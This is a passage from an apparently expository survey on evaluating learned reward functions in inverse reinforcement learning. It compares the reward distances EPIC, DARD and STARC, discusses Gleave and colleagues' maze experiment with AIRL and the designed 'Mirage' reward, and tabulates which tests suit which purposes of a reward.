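Restricting the reward to states removes ambiguity that hinders transfer, but it also rules out some motives. Suppose the expert's true reward is $(3, -2)$, so it prefers room L but dislikes the heavy left door. A program that can't assign rewards to doors will wrongly conclude that the expert prefers room R by 1. If someone fits a lighter door, so that $a$ falls to 0, the expert will go left 88.1% of the time, while the learned reward still predicts that it will go right 73.1% of the time.

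How much this matters varies by task. Fu and colleagues found that the state-only version of AIRL scored less than half as much as the unrestricted version on the running cheetah, but the losses were much smaller for the ant (1,089 against 1,239) and a simulated swimmer (136 against 139).

Making a reward easier to read can similarly make its predictions less accurate. Suppose the expert goes right 73.1% of the time on weekdays and 88.1% at weekends. A reward with a single number for room R is easy to read, but a program that fits it to all the evenings predicts 77.4% every day, which is too high for weekdays and too low for weekends. With only a few recorded evenings, though, the single number may predict better than two numbers, because each of the two would be fitted to less data.

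### What each test can detect

Most researchers judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and checking how the policy behaves. This suits imitation, but it has the drawbacks described in the section on readability. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how a bad reward can pass if the test environment doesn't expose its faults. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the program has learned to rank A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the person likes least.

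They proposed measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one directly, without training a policy. Their distance, EPIC, first removes any potential shaping:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn from distributions the tester chooses. Applying the same operation to the other reward gives a second set of numbers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets over a wide range of transitions, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

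The EPIC calculation doesn't use the dynamics, so it can include transitions that are impossible in the training environment but might happen elsewhere. In one small grid, two rewards led to the same best route past a cliff, but their EPIC distance was 0.27, and their best routes differed when the floor was slippery. A small EPIC distance also limits how much a user can lose under new dynamics, as long as the tester's transitions cover those the policies would meet.

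*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) treats unlikely transitions in the opposite way. Its distance measure, DARD, uses the dynamics to avoid evaluating a learned reward far outside its training data. This suits a user who expects the dynamics to stay much the same.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. If the STARC distance is small, optimising one reward instead of the other loses at most a small share of the gap in value between the best and worst policies. If it is large, the loss can be a large share of that gap. A small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee that the share is small, because EPIC's limit on the loss depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even if policies differ little in value.

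One version of STARC calculates how much better each action is than acting at random, then ignores scale. In the original hallway, going right is better than a random choice by 0.5 under all three rewards in the table, so the distances between them are zero. After the swap, the figure is −0.5 for $(0, 1)$, 0.5 for $(1, 0)$ and 2.5 for $(3, -2)$. The reward $(0, 1)$ is now as far from the others as possible. Testing whether a reward will transfer therefore requires calculating the distance with the new dynamics.

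Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 49,152 pairs of rewards, and checked how well each distance predicted the loss from optimising the wrong reward of the pair. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. But distances estimated from samples can be inaccurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, compared with 1.71 for opposite rewards.

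All these distances need the true reward for comparison. Michaud and colleagues object that people use reward learning when nobody can write that reward down. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, since a reward that several methods produce is more likely to be right. But methods built on the same wrong assumption, such as that the expert cares only about states, could all produce the same wrong reward.

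Testing whether people understand a reward requires another approach. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* measures how well someone can predict the average reward of new trajectories after seeing an explanation, but it tested a neural network instead of a person. In the studies reviewed by *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, people had to distinguish the best plan from an adequate one or predict what a system would do. Behaviour is harder to predict than reward when the reward includes shaping, which can mislead even a reader who knows every reward value.

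### A reward that passed one test and failed another

Gleave and colleagues give a clear example in the maze where an agent must get around a wall. They learned rewards with AIRL and two other methods, one given the true reward's values and the other given preferences based on them. They then trained new policies on each finished reward, both in the original maze and with the wall moved. They also designed a reward, Mirage, that is correct everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Scores closer to zero are better. The last column gives the EPIC distance from the true reward, calculated from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

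| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 | 0.00 |
| Learned from reward values | – | −5.5 | −6.3 | 0.03 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.6 | −5.0 | 0.06 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 | 0.40 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 | 0.89 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 | 0.40 |

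The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, which is enough for a user who wants only imitation. But new policies trained on the same rewards did badly even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the first policy made by the end of training, but not for the different moves a new policy makes early in training.

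This result contradicts Zhang and colleagues' argument that a good policy can't come from a bad reward, so ensuring that the policy is good is enough. But AIRL doesn't always fail in this way. Fu and colleagues successfully trained new policies on a state-only AIRL reward in the same kind of maze, as did Zhang and colleagues with PPO. The outcome seems to depend on the details of training.

Mirage shows that a distance can be misleading too. When Gleave and colleagues calculated Mirage's distance only from random behaviour, it was 0.02, lower than for either of the two rewards that worked. When they used only expert behaviour, it was practically zero. Neither the random agent nor the expert went near the misleading spot often enough to reveal it.

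### When one reward serves several purposes

The purposes don't always conflict. In the same experiment, the reward learned from preferences was close to the true one, trained good policies and still worked after the wall moved. Sapora and colleagues' rewards, written as code, were often readable and trained strong policies. Fanconi and colleagues used one learned reward to train a model, choose between its answers and locate its errors, although how dense the scores should be depended on the use.

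Transfer can also provide evidence for an explanation. Suppose an observer of the original hallway believes that the expert likes room R, and predicts that the expert will mostly go left after the swap. If the expert then goes left on seven of the first ten evenings, the odds of $(0, 1)$ against $(1, 0)$ rise by a factor of about 55. A fixed bonus provides no such evidence, because the expert would respond to it in the same way under all three rewards. Even the swap can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational expert.

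The more environments a reward has to work in, the fewer rewards are acceptable, so the demands of transfer and explanation become more similar. They may never be identical. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone can completely eliminate ambiguity and wrong assumptions about the expert, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It is therefore worth deciding what a reward is for before choosing the data and the test.

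| Purpose | What must be right | What may stay ambiguous | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the expert in the same environment | The behaviour that the learner ends up with | The motive, and the reward in states the learner never reaches | Compare the trained policy with the expert |
| Train new policies later | The reward wherever a beginner might go, with enough variation to learn from | Shaping that doesn't change the best behaviour | Train from scratch on the finished reward |
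| Transfer to new dynamics | The best behaviour in every environment where someone will use the reward | Differences that don't affect behaviour in any of them | Train under the new dynamics; if the true reward is known, measure STARC with those dynamics or EPIC over varied transitions |
| Forecast the response to a fixed payment | How the expert chooses, and the payment's worth relative to the reward | Potential shaping | Compare the forecast with the actual response |
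| Explain the expert | What the expert wants, believes and can plan | The overall scale | Find a situation where rival explanations predict different behaviour, or study the expert's brain or program |
| Let people check the reward | Readers' understanding of what the reward favours | Which of several equivalent forms they read | Ask people to predict behaviour in new cases and find deliberate mistakes |
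| Do better than the expert | The ranking of behaviour that nobody demonstrated | Scale and potential shaping | Judge the new behaviour by a standard that wasn't used to learn the reward |
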